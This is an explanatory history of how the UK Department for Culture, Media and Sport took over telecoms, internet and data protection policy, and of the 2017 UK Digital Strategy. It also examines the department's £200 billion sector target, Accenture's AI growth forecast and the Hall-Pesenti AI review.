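# How the UK culture department took on digital policy: the 2017 Digital Strategy and change of name

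## How digital policy reached the culture department, 1992 to 2016

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) is the UK ministry for the arts, broadcasting, museums, sport and tourism. Between 2010 and 2016 it also took over telecoms, broadband, internet policy and data protection from other ministries, with the largest single change on 21 December 2010. These new responsibilities are why a culture department published the UK Digital Strategy in March 2017, with its plans for an artificial intelligence industry, and why the government added "Digital" to the department's name four months later. Sue Owen, then the department's most senior civil servant, told colleagues in *25 years of DCMS* (2017) that the name changed because its work had changed "dramatically" since 2012.

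John Major's government set the department up in April 1992 as the Department of National Heritage, combining parts of six ministries, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. The government's short history, *Department of National Heritage*, lists tourism, sport, film, broadcasting, the arts, historic sites and the royal parks among the department's subjects. Tony Blair renamed it in July 1997. In a written answer in Hansard (1997), he said the department should create wealth and employment as well as support creativity, and he added the music industries to its work. Chris Smith, the Secretary of State, called the old name "backward-looking", though Lister (1997), in *Heritage department is consigned to history*, pointed out that the new one left out tourism. The department therefore had a stated economic purpose thirteen years before it became responsible for the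 telecoms industry.

### How a prime minister moves work between ministries

A machinery-of-government change is Whitehall's term for creating, merging or renaming departments, or moving work between them. The prime minister decides on these changes. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so any Secretary of State can lawfully use them. The prime minister can therefore move work from one to another by simple decision and then inform Parliament in a written statement. The government set out this doctrine in 2007, in a reply to MPs that makes up most of the Public Administration Select Committee's *Third Special Report*.

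To move a function that an Act gives to a particular minister, such as the Lord Chancellor, the prime minister needs a transfer of functions order, a legal instrument that the monarch makes on ministers' advice under the *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975*. Governments also use these orders after moves that need only the prime minister's decision, to pass property, contracts and debts to the new minister and to correct the minister's title in older laws. Either House of Parliament can annul an order, but only an order that abolishes a department needs Parliament's approval in advance.

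The committee had wanted both Houses to approve every significant change before it happened. Ministers refused, saying this would stop a prime minister from acting quickly, but agreed that Parliament and the electorate had a right to know the reasoning.

In *Creating and dismantling government departments*, the Institute for Government put the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to another £34 million in lost productivity. It also found that prime ministers rush most changes through, to send a political signal or to reward allies. In another study, the Institute found that prime ministers had often announced new structures with little or no planning.

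Several of the transfers to DCMS included the "sponsorship" of a regulator. The government's *Arm's length body sponsorship code of good practice* (2022) defines this as maintaining an effective working relationship between a department and a public body. In practice, the two sign a framework agreement. The National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021) explains that this agreement sets out the body's role and its lines of accountability to the department. The department does not make the regulator's decisions. Departments also sponsor industries, in the looser sense of acting as an industry's main contact in government.

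### Vince Cable and the transfer of December 2010

In 2010 most digital policy sat in the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS). DCMS was involved through Ed Vaizey, a junior minister who worked for both departments. BIS also had the final say on large media takeovers. That summer Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which owned 39% of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, sought to buy the rest.

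The Business Secretary was Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat in David Cameron's Conservative-led coalition. He had to decide on the BSkyB bid quasi-judicially, meaning on the evidence and without any appearance of bias. Two Daily Telegraph reporters posing as constituents then secretly recorded Cable telling them "I have declared war on Mr Murdoch". The BBC's *Vince Cable to stay on as Business Secretary* reported the remark and Downing Street's response that it was "totally unacceptable and inappropriate".

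The BBC's business editor had published the remark at 2.30pm on 21 December. Lord Justice Leveson reconstructed the rest of the afternoon in *Media Policy*, a chapter of his inquiry's 2012 report on relations between press and politicians. Cameron met senior advisers at four o'clock. George Osborne, the Chancellor, wanted to avoid a resignation, which would have forced a reshuffle just before Christmas and strained the coalition in its first year. Jeremy Heywood, the top official in Downing Street, suggested leaving Cable in post and moving the responsibility. The government's chief lawyer agreed by telephone that Cable could no longer decide the bid and warned against passing it to a junior minister in BIS. At 4.58pm, with the legal advice still coming in, Osborne texted Jeremy Hunt, the Culture Secretary: "I hope you like the solution!"

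Cameron told the inquiry that it made sense for one department to handle both media competition and media regulation. Osborne thought it natural for the work to go to "the department for media". These are fair reasons for moving the BSkyB decision, and perhaps the oversight of broadcasters, but they do not explain why broadband and mobile networks moved too. The Downing Street statement that evening gave Hunt all "competition and policy issues relating to media, broadcasting, digital and telecoms sectors". One likely reason is that Ofcom, the communications regulator, regulates phone companies as well as television, so a department that took over responsibility for Ofcom would find it awkward to leave telecoms policy with another department.

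Nobody had yet worked out what the words covered. The next day the Cabinet Secretary, Gus O'Donnell, wrote to Cameron that the changes were "almost entirely administrative transfers" and could take effect at once. In the same note O'Donnell (2010) reported that officials were still establishing "precisely which functions" would move, and advised leaving the Royal Mail with BIS. The answer took four weeks. On 18 January 2011 Cameron (2011), in *Competition and Policy (Media, Broadcasting, Digital and Telecoms Sectors)*, gave Parliament the list:

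- merger and competition cases in these sectors
- sponsorship of the telecoms industry, both fixed-line and mobile
- sponsorship of the content industries, among them publishing and computer games
- telecoms policy, and the job of applying EU telecoms rules in the UK
- broadband, including Broadband Delivery UK, the team in charge of the roll-out
- internet policy and governance, and putting the Digital Economy Act into effect
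- spectrum, the airwaves that radio, television and mobile phones use
- the Crown guarantee behind BT's pension scheme
- sponsorship of Ofcom, apart from its work on post
- the whole of the digital television switchover and the plan for digital radio

BIS kept IT services, software, electronics and the manufacture of telecoms equipment. Vaizey stopped being a joint minister and answered to Hunt alone.

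About 70 staff moved with the work. Press Gazette reported the figure at the time, and DCMS's senior official later confirmed it to the inquiry. An official wrote in the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Machinery of government changes* (2011), the email that sent the January list to its contacts, that staff transfers were "still being worked out". Woodcock (2011) reported in *Vince Cable's Murdoch gaffe cost £300,000* that the government put the cost at £300,000, with £280,000 for IT changes and £20,000 for moving people and materials. This was low for a Whitehall reorganisation, but Labour's John Denham called it public money spent to "media-manage" Cable's failings.

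*The Transfer of Functions (Media and Telecommunications etc.) Order 2011* took effect on 13 April, nearly four months after the work had moved, so Parliament's one formal chance to object concerned a change that had already been made. The Order transferred powers under fourteen mostly obscure provisions about telecoms operators and their equipment, found in laws on new towns, planning, housing and Crossrail. For everything else, it recognised what Cameron had already done and passed the related property, rights and liabilities to Hunt.

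News Corporation withdrew its bid in July 2011, during the scandal over phone hacking at its newspapers, but DCMS kept responsibility for telecoms, digital policy and Ofcom. A year later the Labour peer Lord Whitty asked ministers to reconsider. In Hansard's *Media Oversight* (2012), he accepted that Cameron had to take the BSkyB case away from Cable, but saw "no logic" in moving those responsibilities with it, and no benefit to consumers or small firms. Baroness Garden replied for the government that DCMS now held "the full value chain of the technology industries", from infrastructure to content regulation to the creative industries.

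That argument, made eighteen months after the event, was better than any offered in December 2010. But it overstated the position, because BIS had kept software, IT services and electronics, which are large parts of the technology value chain. Lord Sugar, the businessman, thought the location didn't matter as long as the officials understood the industry.

### Joint working, then a single unit

Cameron returned to a shared minister in July 2014, when he made Vaizey Minister of State for Culture and the Digital Economy in both BIS and DCMS. The two departments set up a joint Digital Economy Unit at about the same time. These changes reversed part of the January 2011 settlement. Some arrangement of this kind was hard to avoid because responsibility for the industries was still divided, with DCMS covering networks and BIS covering software firms.

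The joint unit lasted less than a year. On 1 June 2015, shortly after the general election, it moved wholly into DCMS. Asked why, Vaizey wrote in the UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2015) that the aim was "to create a strong focus on the Digital Economy within Government", building on the joint unit's success. This was the first time a minister had justified a transfer on digital grounds when it happened, though Vaizey gave no evidence of the unit's success. The move also left out digital inclusion, the work of helping people and small organisations to get online, which stayed with a team in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

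### Data protection, September 2015

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. No department had ever been the obvious one to handle it. In 1997 it belonged to a Home Office unit that also dealt with liquor and gambling, and by 2015 it was with the Ministry of Justice. On 17 September 2015 Cameron moved it to DCMS, together with sponsorship of The National Archives and of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the independent regulator of data protection and freedom of information. Policy on the government's own records went to the Cabinet Office. Cameron gave no reason for the changes in his written statement to the UK Parliament, which was a few lines long. Because the law on public records assigned duties to the Lord Chancellor, he added that these would transfer "as necessary".

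The data protection specialist Chris Pounder called the transfer of data protection policy to DCMS "a really bad idea". He argued in *Government fragments data protection policy* that it split the subject among three departments. The Ministry of Justice kept human rights policy, including the right to private life, on which data protection partly rests. The Cabinet Office had records management, freedom of information and the security of personal data in the public sector. DCMS had the rest, including the rules for police use of data, a field in which it had little experience. Pounder expected privacy to become "more subservient to the economic priorities of this Government".

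Pounder guessed that the unstated reason was a joined-up digital economy policy, but rejected that reason. The government's digital economy strategy of February 2015 did not contain the words "data protection". This omission is good evidence that ministers had not thought of the two subjects together seven months earlier. Pounder also argued that data protection should have been central to the strategy on cost alone, because the strategy promised £120 million over four years and the ICO would spend about £80 million in the same period. The spending comparison is much weaker evidence, since a regulator's budget is a poor guide to which minister should sponsor it.

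Christopher Graham, the Information Commissioner, was calmer about the news. In Out-Law's *DCMS takes on responsibility for UK data protection policy*, he said it made sense for the ICO to be "well connected" to debates about the digital economy, provided that it kept its independence. DCMS was used to independent bodies, and the Ministry of Justice's policy and sponsorship teams would move across with the work. This at least partly answers the worry about expertise, but not Pounder's point about the split from human rights policy, which the government did not address. The government's case for the transfer has to rest on Vaizey's argument in June that if one department is to lead on the digital economy, it should also handle the rules on the personal data that the digital economy uses. That argument is reasonable for the private sector but weaker for the police, hospitals and local councils,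 which do not use personal data as part of an industry.

### July 2016 and the work that stayed elsewhere

Even after the transfers, Vaizey told MPs in March 2016, "I do not think that Government is co-ordinated enough." The minister, giving evidence for the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee's *The Digital Economy* (2016), proposed a review of who did what between BIS and DCMS. The Department for Transport had its own scheme for mobile coverage on trains, the energy department ran smart meters, and the Home Office was building a mobile network for the emergency services. When an MP asked whether Vaizey had the capacity to press other departments to change their rules for new technology, the minister replied that it "would be difficult for me to say that I did".

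DCMS had limited resources for taking on digital policy. The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2015-16* (2016) ranked it among the smallest departments in Whitehall. It sponsored 41 arm's-length bodies and faced a 20% cut to its core administration budget. The overview still summarised its responsibilities as arts and culture, communications and media, sport and tourism.

When Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, she replaced BIS and the energy department with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) (Chater, 2016, *How will the tech industry be affected by the new government?*), but left the digital brief at DCMS. Karen Bradley became Culture Secretary, and Matt Hancock moved from the Cabinet Office to take over Vaizey's role. UKAuthority's *Minister expands digital responsibilities in taking over role from Ed Vaizey* treated his background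 as a chance to bring the two departments' digital plans closer together. The only responsibility that DCMS announced gaining along with its new ministers was policy on charities and civil society, which also came from the Cabinet Office and was unrelated to digital policy.

Bradley and Hancock inherited a brief that had been formed more by accident than by design. DCMS got the largest part because Cameron wanted to keep Cable in the cabinet, and officials settled its contents afterwards. The later moves were more deliberate, but they depended on the first. If DCMS had not already held telecoms and internet policy, there would have been little reason to put the Digital Economy Unit there in 2015, and even less reason to add data protection. Two facts suggest some design. Vaizey was working for both departments before Cable met the reporters, so somebody had already seen a connection between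 culture and digital policy. May also left the brief at DCMS when the business department was broken up, though she could have moved it.

At the end of 2016 three departments shared the work.

| Department | Main digital responsibilities |
|---|---|
| DCMS | Telecoms, broadband and spectrum; internet policy; the digital economy; data protection; sponsorship of Ofcom and the ICO |
| BEIS | Research funding; most science and innovation policy; digital signatures |
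| Cabinet Office | The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and sets standards for online public services; data sharing between public bodies; open data; data ethics |

Some of the gaps in DCMS's remit mattered particularly for artificial intelligence. DCMS made the rules on personal data but did not decide how public bodies shared their data, and it did not control funding for university research. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2018), it took on data ethics only in April 2018, along with a joint lead with BEIS on the government's relationship with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science.

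## The UK Digital Strategy of March 2017

DCMS published the UK Digital Strategy on 1 March 2017, about a year later than planned. Vaizey had promised it for early 2016, according to Out-Law's *UK government under pressure to reveal digital strategy*, and officials had finished the text by March 2016. Vaizey told MPs that DCMS was "looking for a slot from Downing Street", according to Marrs (2016) in *Government digital strategy unlikely to be published before EU vote*. Because ministers avoid new announcements in the weeks before a vote, he expected to publish after the June referendum on leaving the European Union, "when the decks have been cleared".

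Instead the country voted to leave, Cameron resigned, and May and her new ministers took over in July. That month the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee asked how the strategy would deal with the result (Out-Law, 2016). The reply, which came around the turn of the year, did not answer the question or give a publication date. Burns (2017), in *A fresh round of government evasions on digital*, wrote that ministers had "completely ignored the original question". Iain Wright, chair of the successor committee, urged ministers not to leave the digital economy "in limbo for the next two years", according to UKAuthority's *MPs complain of new delay on digital economy strategy*.

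Stephen Metcalfe, who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, argued that other projects, such as the government's approach to digital skills, depended on the missing strategy, according to Silicon UK's *MPs ‘Disappointed’ At Lack Of Government Digital Strategy*.

The referendum explains why a finished draft was still unpublished in the summer of 2016, but it is a weaker explanation for the next eight months of delay. May's government was writing an Industrial Strategy, its programme to raise productivity, and issued a green paper (a consultation document) on it on 23 January 2017. A digital strategy published before then might have contradicted it, which is probably part of the reason for the delay. At the launch, Bradley said only that the government had "taken our time getting it absolutely right" (*Karen Bradley's UK Digital Strategy Speech*).

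### The Industrial Strategy applied to digital

The green paper had ten "pillars", including skills, infrastructure, public procurement and growth outside London. Its method was to build on the country's economic strengths and tackle its weaknesses. Bradley wrote in the *Ministerial foreword* that the Digital Strategy "applies this framework to the digital economy".

Ministers picked out strengths including financial technology, video games and artificial intelligence, but ordinary firms were slow to use digital tools. Fewer than 20% of UK enterprises used software to share information internally, against 40% in France and more than 55% in Germany, according to the UK government's *The wider economy* chapter. Ministers hoped that closing such gaps would help the UK catch up with other rich countries in productivity.

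The Digital Strategy also adopted the green paper's main tool for helping particular industries, the sector deal, in which government and an industry each make commitments to help that industry grow. Companies had to propose the deals. Two reviews, one of artificial intelligence and one of the creative industries, were to help prepare for possible deals.

### Seven strands, several departments

The strategy had seven strands, each with its own chapter.

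| Strand | Main commitment | Sum and date | Who had to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Investment in full fibre and 5G; a universal service obligation for broadband | Over £1 billion; obligation by 2020 | DCMS, with Ofcom |
| Digital skills | Free basic training for adults in England; a Digital Skills Partnership | Over 4 million places pledged by companies, most by 2020 | Department for Education (training); DCMS (partnership) |
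| Digital sectors | Growth in the sectors' yearly contribution to the economy | £200 billion by 2025 | DCMS, with BEIS and the Department for International Trade |
| Wider economy | A Productivity Council led by business | £13 million; no date | BEIS |
| Cyberspace | Stronger cyber security; age checks for online pornography | £1.9 billion over five years; no date for age checks | Cabinet Office and the intelligence agency GCHQ (security); DCMS (age checks) |
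| Digital government | 25 million accounts on GOV.UK Verify, an identity service | End of 2020 | GDS, in the Cabinet Office |
| Data | Implementation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | DCMS |

Bradley's department could therefore deliver only part of its strategy. The digital government strand largely restated a plan that the Cabinet Office had published three weeks earlier. The UK government's *Summary and Annex* (2017) added long lists of other departments' projects, including £4.2 billion for health technology over five years and £1.3 billion for the tax authority. Vaizey had described this co-ordination problem to MPs a year before. Bradley responded by chairing a Digital Economy Council of ministers and technology companies, but this role gave her no power over other departments.

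The broadband obligation gave people a right to request a connection. In the *Connectivity* chapter, ministers promised every home and business an affordable connection fast enough for "an average family", provided that the installation cost stayed below a reasonable limit, which they had not yet set. The speed under discussion was 10 megabits per second (Mbps), though the House of Lords wanted 30.

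The UK government's *Executive summary* limited the free training to England, where Westminster controls adult education, although Bradley told the launch audience that it would help "every adult in the UK" who lacked core digital skills. The government's *Digital skills and inclusion* chapter added that the training would be free only where colleges and other providers offered it as part of publicly funded courses.

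The Digital Skills Partnership was meant to bring order to the many training schemes that companies and charities already ran, and to match them to local job vacancies. Its "more than four million" free training opportunities came from companies. The launch press release, the UK government's *Digital Strategy to make Britain the best place in the world*, gave numbers for five of them:

- Lloyds Banking Group: 2.5 million individuals, charities and small firms by 2020
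- Barclays: up to 1 million people in 2017, plus 45,000 children learning to code
- BT: 500,000 children, reached through their teachers, by summer 2018
- Accenture: as many as 100,000 people
- HP Foundation: 6,000 people over five years

These add up to about 4.15 million, and the two banks account for 85% of the total. Lloyds's training was to include internet banking, a useful skill that also saves banks money. The total counts the people companies hoped to reach, so we can't tell from it how many would learn anything an employer wanted.

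The GDPR is the European Union's law on personal data. In the strategy's *Data* chapter, ministers promised to implement it despite the vote to leave the EU, because firms needed to keep exchanging data with the other 27 member states. The regulation was due to apply in May 2018, when the UK would still be a member, so ministers had little choice about the date. The commitment was useful mainly as a signal that the UK did not plan to loosen its data protection rules as it left.

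### Old money and new

Almost all the large sums in the strategy had been announced before. The £1 billion for digital infrastructure came from the Autumn Statement of November 2016, as the press release acknowledged. This funding consisted of £740 million from the National Productivity Investment Fund, for fibre and 5G, and £400 million for a Digital Infrastructure Investment Fund that would lend to or invest in new fibre companies alongside private investors. A week after the strategy was published, the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, confirmed the £1 billion again in the Budget, according to HSF Kramer's *UK government publishes 5G strategy* (2017).

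The same Autumn Statement had already provided £4.7 billion for research and development, £450 million for digital railway signalling and the £13 million for the Productivity Council. The £1.9 billion for cyber security went back further, to the defence review of 2015, according to the UK government's *A safe and secure cyberspace* chapter.

Little of the strategy's headline spending appeared to be new. Ministers had announced £17.3 million of university grants for robotics and artificial intelligence a few days earlier, and the skills chapter included £1.1 million for digital inclusion projects through the NHS. Together these come to less than 2% of the infrastructure money. The strategy also included a competition for financial technology to help people who struggle to manage their money, but with no published budget. The strategy still had value because its rules on broadband, data and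 age checks needed legislation more than money.

### Reception

*New UK Digital Strategy Sees Government Reiterate Broadband and 5G Pledges* (2017), from the broadband news site ISPreview, found only one "semi-new" broadband commitment, a forum on business connections chaired by DCMS. The site regretted that ministers had not set targets for 2030. It also quoted Louise Haigh, Labour's digital spokesperson, who attacked the "recycled announcement and meagre commitments". She said that ministers were announcing one fund for the fourth time, and that only 7% of homes and businesses would have full fibre by 2020, a level that Latvia and Lithuania had reached in 2012.

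Business groups were more positive. Josh Hardie of the CBI, the employers' organisation, called the focus on skills, connectivity and innovation a "useful framework", and Gerard Grech of Tech City UK, a government-backed body that promoted technology firms, praised an "ambitious road map". Both comments come from the government's press release, which also carried praise from Google and Lloyds, two companies that had made pledges in the strategy. Independent statements were also fairly positive. *Data at the Heart of the UK Digital Strategy* (2017), from the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the attention to data. *Government confirms a full fibre future for the UK* (2017), from the fibre network builder CityFibre, welcomed the strategy's direction, but the company wanted firm targets.

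Ministers had anticipated such complaints, describing the strategy as "a framework, not a single document" and as the government's "first word" on the digital future but "not its last". That can be a way to excuse a thin document, and after such a long wait critics had reason to expect more. On broadband, however, the government did follow up. Its Future Telecoms Infrastructure Review of July 2018 set the targets that CityFibre had asked for: full fibre to 15 million premises by 2025 and to the whole country by 2033.

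### The £200 billion target

In the strategy's chapter *The digital sectors*, the UK government set an ambition to raise these sectors' contribution to the economy from £118 billion in 2015 to £200 billion by 2025. These figures are gross value added (GVA), the value of what a sector produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up in production.

Ministers used the term "digital sector" for industries whose main purpose is to process or communicate information electronically. The government defined the wider "digital economy" by jobs, counting everyone in the digital sector plus people in digital occupations elsewhere, such as a programmer at a supermarket. The £200 billion target covers only the digital sector.

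To find the yearly growth rate *g* that the target needed over ten years:

118 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 200

*g* = (200 ÷ 118)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4% a year

At that rate the sector would have produced about £190 billion in 2024. The UK government's *Economic Estimates* (2026), the most recent annual release, put the figure at £177.2 billion, about 7% lower. To reach £200 billion in 2025, the sector would have had to grow by nearly 13% that year, compared with about 5% in 2024. It has therefore very probably missed the target, although the release stops at 2024 and its figure for that year is provisional.

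Ministers did not specify whether they meant £200 billion in cash or in 2015 prices. A cash target is easier to meet, because with inflation at the Bank of England's 2% target, 5.4% growth in cash terms is only about 3.4% in real terms. If they meant 2015 prices, and the figures are adjusted for general inflation, the shortfall is much larger.

The official statisticians, however, adjust output for the sector's own prices, which have fallen as customers get more for the same money. By that measure, output grew by 152% between 2010 and 2024, or 6.8% a year, well above the target rate. Much of this growth came from telecoms, whose output they estimate rose more than elevenfold. Yet in cash terms the sector's share of the economy fell slightly, from just over 7% in 2015 to 6.8% in 2024.

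Statisticians also revise the estimates. DCMS (2024) put the sector at £158.3 billion in 2022. The first estimate for 2023 was £153.5 billion, which statisticians then raised to £168.5 billion. That £15 billion revision is bigger than the gap between the 2024 estimate and the target path. They have revised the earlier years as well, so the original £118 billion is only roughly comparable with a 2024 figure from the new series.

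Today's figures include publishing, film, television and music, but the strategy's note on definitions quoted only an international test for information and communication technology, so it is also unclear whether the £118 billion covered the same industries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the digital brief in 2023. Its technical report, *Economic Estimates* (2026), notes that the industry codes date from 2007 and cannot identify artificial intelligence or cyber security firms, and that the total leaves out digital work in fields such as health care and construction.

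Even a clear success would have been hard to credit to the strategy, because the sector was already growing quickly before 2017 and nobody set out how much of the extra £82 billion the government's measures were supposed to produce.

### Three other promises

GOV.UK Verify let people prove their identity to government websites through private companies approved by the government. In the strategy's *Digital government* chapter, ministers aimed for 25 million people to have accounts by the end of 2020. The National Audit Office found that 3.6 million had signed up by February 2019 and projected about 5.4 million by the deadline, far short of the target. The Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office were responsible for Verify, not the culture department. The government closed the service in 2023.

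DCMS itself was responsible for the age checks. Ministers promised to require commercial pornography websites to verify that their users were adults, and Parliament legislated for this in the Digital Economy Act 2017. After repeated delays, the government dropped the scheme in October 2019, saying it would pursue the same aim through wider legislation on online harms. Websites did not have to carry out effective checks until July 2025, more than eight years after the strategy, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

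The government kept its promise on broadband. By 2018 it had legislated for a right to request at least 10 Mbps, according to the UK government's *Future Telecoms Infrastructure Review*. People could use the right from March 2020. Where a connection would cost more than £3,400 to build, the customer had to pay the excess, so the most remote homes could still go without. The standard was also modest, since more than 80% of small and medium-sized firms could already get 30 Mbps when the strategy came out.

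In June 2020, Culture Secretary Oliver Dowden announced a new digital strategy to support growth after the pandemic and promised it for that autumn. Horton (2021) reported in *Government delays publishing digital strategy* that it had been delayed until 2021, with no set date. It appeared in 2022 and replaced the 2017 strategy as the government's plan for the digital economy. The web page for *UK digital strategy (2017)* (UK government, 2017) now directs readers to the newer strategy and has a notice that the old text "may include outdated information".

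## Artificial intelligence as an economic opportunity, 2017 to 2018

DCMS announced its plans for artificial intelligence (AI) three days before the rest of the Digital Strategy. Its press release of 26 February 2017, *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, announced a review into growing the industry and a set of university grants. It also included a forecast that AI could add £654 billion to the economy by 2035.

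In the notes for editors, officials defined AI as computers and software that "support behaviour comparable in some ways to human capabilities" and can use information to improve their own performance. Their examples included phone assistants such as Siri, fraud detection at banks, and film recommendations. The strategy's *Data* chapter used a narrower definition, software that "specialises in a single area or task", taken from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's October 2016 report on robotics and AI. The chapter's examples were translation, search engines and spam filters. Both lists fairly represented the AI that most people used in 2017. They also made AI look like any other promising kind of software, which ministers could support in much the same way as video games or financial technology.

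The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research, paid for the grants, which were worth £17.3 million. Research funding was the responsibility of BEIS, not DCMS. *The digital sectors*, the strategy's chapter on industry, states that £6.5 million of the money was capital for a network of robotics researchers. Both projects named in the chapter involved robots. The University of Manchester would build them for nuclear sites, and Imperial College London would work on tiny ones for surgery.

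The strategy dealt briefly with the risks of AI. In the data chapter, ministers wrote that AI must not "discriminate unfairly or make judgmental, prejudicial or dangerous decisions", and that people must be able to trust its results. The passage contains no measures and does not mention jobs. Instead, ministers pointed to a Government Office for Science report on AI in decision-making, and to work on governing data by two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy. They promised to consider the findings, but kept the studies separate from the review of the industry.

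### What the £654 billion meant

The forecast came from Accenture, a technology and management consultancy that had also pledged training places for the strategy. Two of its executives, Purdy and Daugherty, modelled 12 rich countries in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* (2016), with help from the consultancy Frontier Economics. They estimated that the UK would produce $3,206 billion in 2035 without AI and $4,020 billion with it. The difference of $814 billion is extra output in 2035 alone, not a total built up over two decades or the size of the AI industry.

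This was easy to miss in the press release, because DCMS wrote that AI could add the money "by 2035". Accenture had used the same words in its publicity, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, but Purdy and Daugherty wrote "in 2035". They expected AI to make the economy about 25% larger than it would otherwise have been.

Economists usually put growth down to more capital, more labour, or better use of the two, which they call total factor productivity. Purdy and Daugherty added AI as a factor of its own, arguing that it does work as people do and, unlike ordinary machines, gets better with time. They then worked in four steps:

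1. They took estimates by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of which tasks machines could perform, and applied them to each country's mix of jobs and industries.
2. They assumed that the economy would put half of that potential to use.
3. They adjusted the result for how ready each country was to absorb new technology, measured against the United States.
4. They put these figures into a growth model adapted from one by the economist Robin Hanson, and assumed that employment would stay constant in the long run.

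About nine-tenths of the UK's gain comes from treating AI as a separate factor. Only $78 billion of the $814 billion comes from total factor productivity, which is how Accenture says electricity and railways raised growth. If AI works like those technologies, the headline figure of £654 billion a year falls to about £63 billion.

The timing was demanding too. Purdy and Daugherty expected AI to raise the UK's annual growth rate from 2.5% to 3.9%. At that pace an economy needs about 17 years to become 25% larger than it would have been:

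(1.039 ÷ 1.025)¹⁷ ≈ 1.26

To reach the 2035 figure, the faster growth would have had to begin in about 2018. The UK economy grew by less than 2% in both 2018 and 2019.

Accenture's forecast assumed that total employment would not fall, so it is not evidence that AI will leave employment intact. The forecast used research by Frey and Osborne that had become famous for estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frontier Economics' *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* added the condition that the gains would come "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly".

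In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Bellon, Deb and colleagues modelled how the uptake of AI depends on conditions such as regulation and skills, instead of assuming a level of uptake. They found that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together increase the gains in output by two-thirds. If they are right, Accenture's 50% figure was as much a guess about future policy as about technology.

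Accenture worked in dollars, so the sterling figure changed with the exchange rate. When the review reported in October 2017, the forecast had become £630 billion in the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017).

| Date | Dollars to the pound | $814 billion in sterling |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the referendum, June 2016 | About 1.48 | About £550 billion |
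| DCMS press release, February 2017 | 1.24 | £654 billion |
| Release on the review, October 2017 | 1.29 | £630 billion |

The forecast had not been revised in those eight months, but the government had converted it at a stronger exchange rate for the pound, which reduced the estimated benefits of AI by £24 billion. By the same calculation, the pound's fall after the referendum had added about £100 billion to the figure in DCMS's headline.

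In April 2018 the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* cited a different forecast, from the accountancy firm PwC, of a gain of £200 billion, or 10% of GDP, by 2030. The two forecasts have different end dates, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the government's policy did not change when the figure it cited went from £654 billion to £200 billion in 14 months, so it was not relying much on either number.

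### The Hall-Pesenti review

The reviewers were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran BenevolentTech, the technology arm of a British AI company. Pesenti had earlier led the development of IBM's Watson platform. Ministers asked them to consider how industry and government could help the AI industry grow, and to look at skills, access to data, and finance. The remit left ethics to the two academies. It also left out robotics, which is odd given the grants that DCMS had announced alongside the review. The government called the review both "independent" and "industry-led". It was not independent of the AI industry, though it may have been independent of ministers.

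Hall and Pesenti's *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, published on 15 October 2017, made 18 recommendations. Three were on data, six on skills, three on research and six on adoption (UK government, *Recommendations of the review*, 2017).

Hall and Pesenti's best-known idea was the data trust. Companies that develop AI need large amounts of data to train it, and hospitals, banks and public bodies hold data that is too personal or commercially sensitive to publish. A data trust is a written agreement that lets such organisations share data for a particular purpose and sets out each party's rights and duties. Two hospitals and a software company might use one to train a program that reads scans, after agreeing who could see the images and who would benefit from the product. Hall and Pesenti wanted government and industry to develop standard arrangements so that new partnerships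 would not have to draw up terms from scratch.

They also wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their data in machine-readable form. They proposed that anyone with the right to read published research should by default have the right to analyse it by computer, as long as the result did not substitute for the original work. DCMS had an interest on both sides, since it was responsible for publishing and music as well as digital policy.

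The reviewers asked industry to pay for an AI master's programme with a first intake of 300 students, and asked government and universities to create at least 200 extra PhD places. They also suggested one-year conversion degrees for graduates in other subjects, and international fellowships run with the Alan Turing Institute. They recommended that the institute become the national institute for AI and no longer belong to just five universities. To encourage adoption, they proposed an AI Council to coordinate the industry, more export support, practical guidance for firms and a programme to prepare the public sector.

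Only one recommendation dealt directly with how AI treats the people it makes decisions about. Hall and Pesenti asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute to develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The idea was useful and went beyond a narrow reading of their remit.

### From the white paper to the sector deal

The Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges", alongside clean growth, transport and an ageing society. It also put AI among the first industries to get a sector deal. Its spending commitments included £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance, and another £20 million for a GovTech Fund to help technology firms develop products for public services. Both matched the review's recommendations on adoption.

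The sector deal followed in April 2018. It took up most of the 18 recommendations, though often in a weaker form.

| Hall and Pesenti's proposal | What the sector deal offered |
|---|---|
| A programme to develop data trusts | Government and industry to "explore" them; no separate sum |
| A default right to mine published research | Nothing |
| 300 master's students, paid for by industry | A first intake of 200, paid for by industry |
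| At least 200 extra PhD places for AI | 200 extra a year by 2020–21, in AI "and related disciplines"; £100 million from government and about £60 million from industry |
| Conversion degrees | Industry, government and universities to assess the case for them |
| Turing AI Fellowships | A first group of 10 fellows |
| A national role for the Alan Turing Institute | Support for its expansion; eight new university partners |
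| A framework for explaining AI decisions | Guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute |
| An AI Council | An AI Council, with a new Office for Artificial Intelligence to support it |

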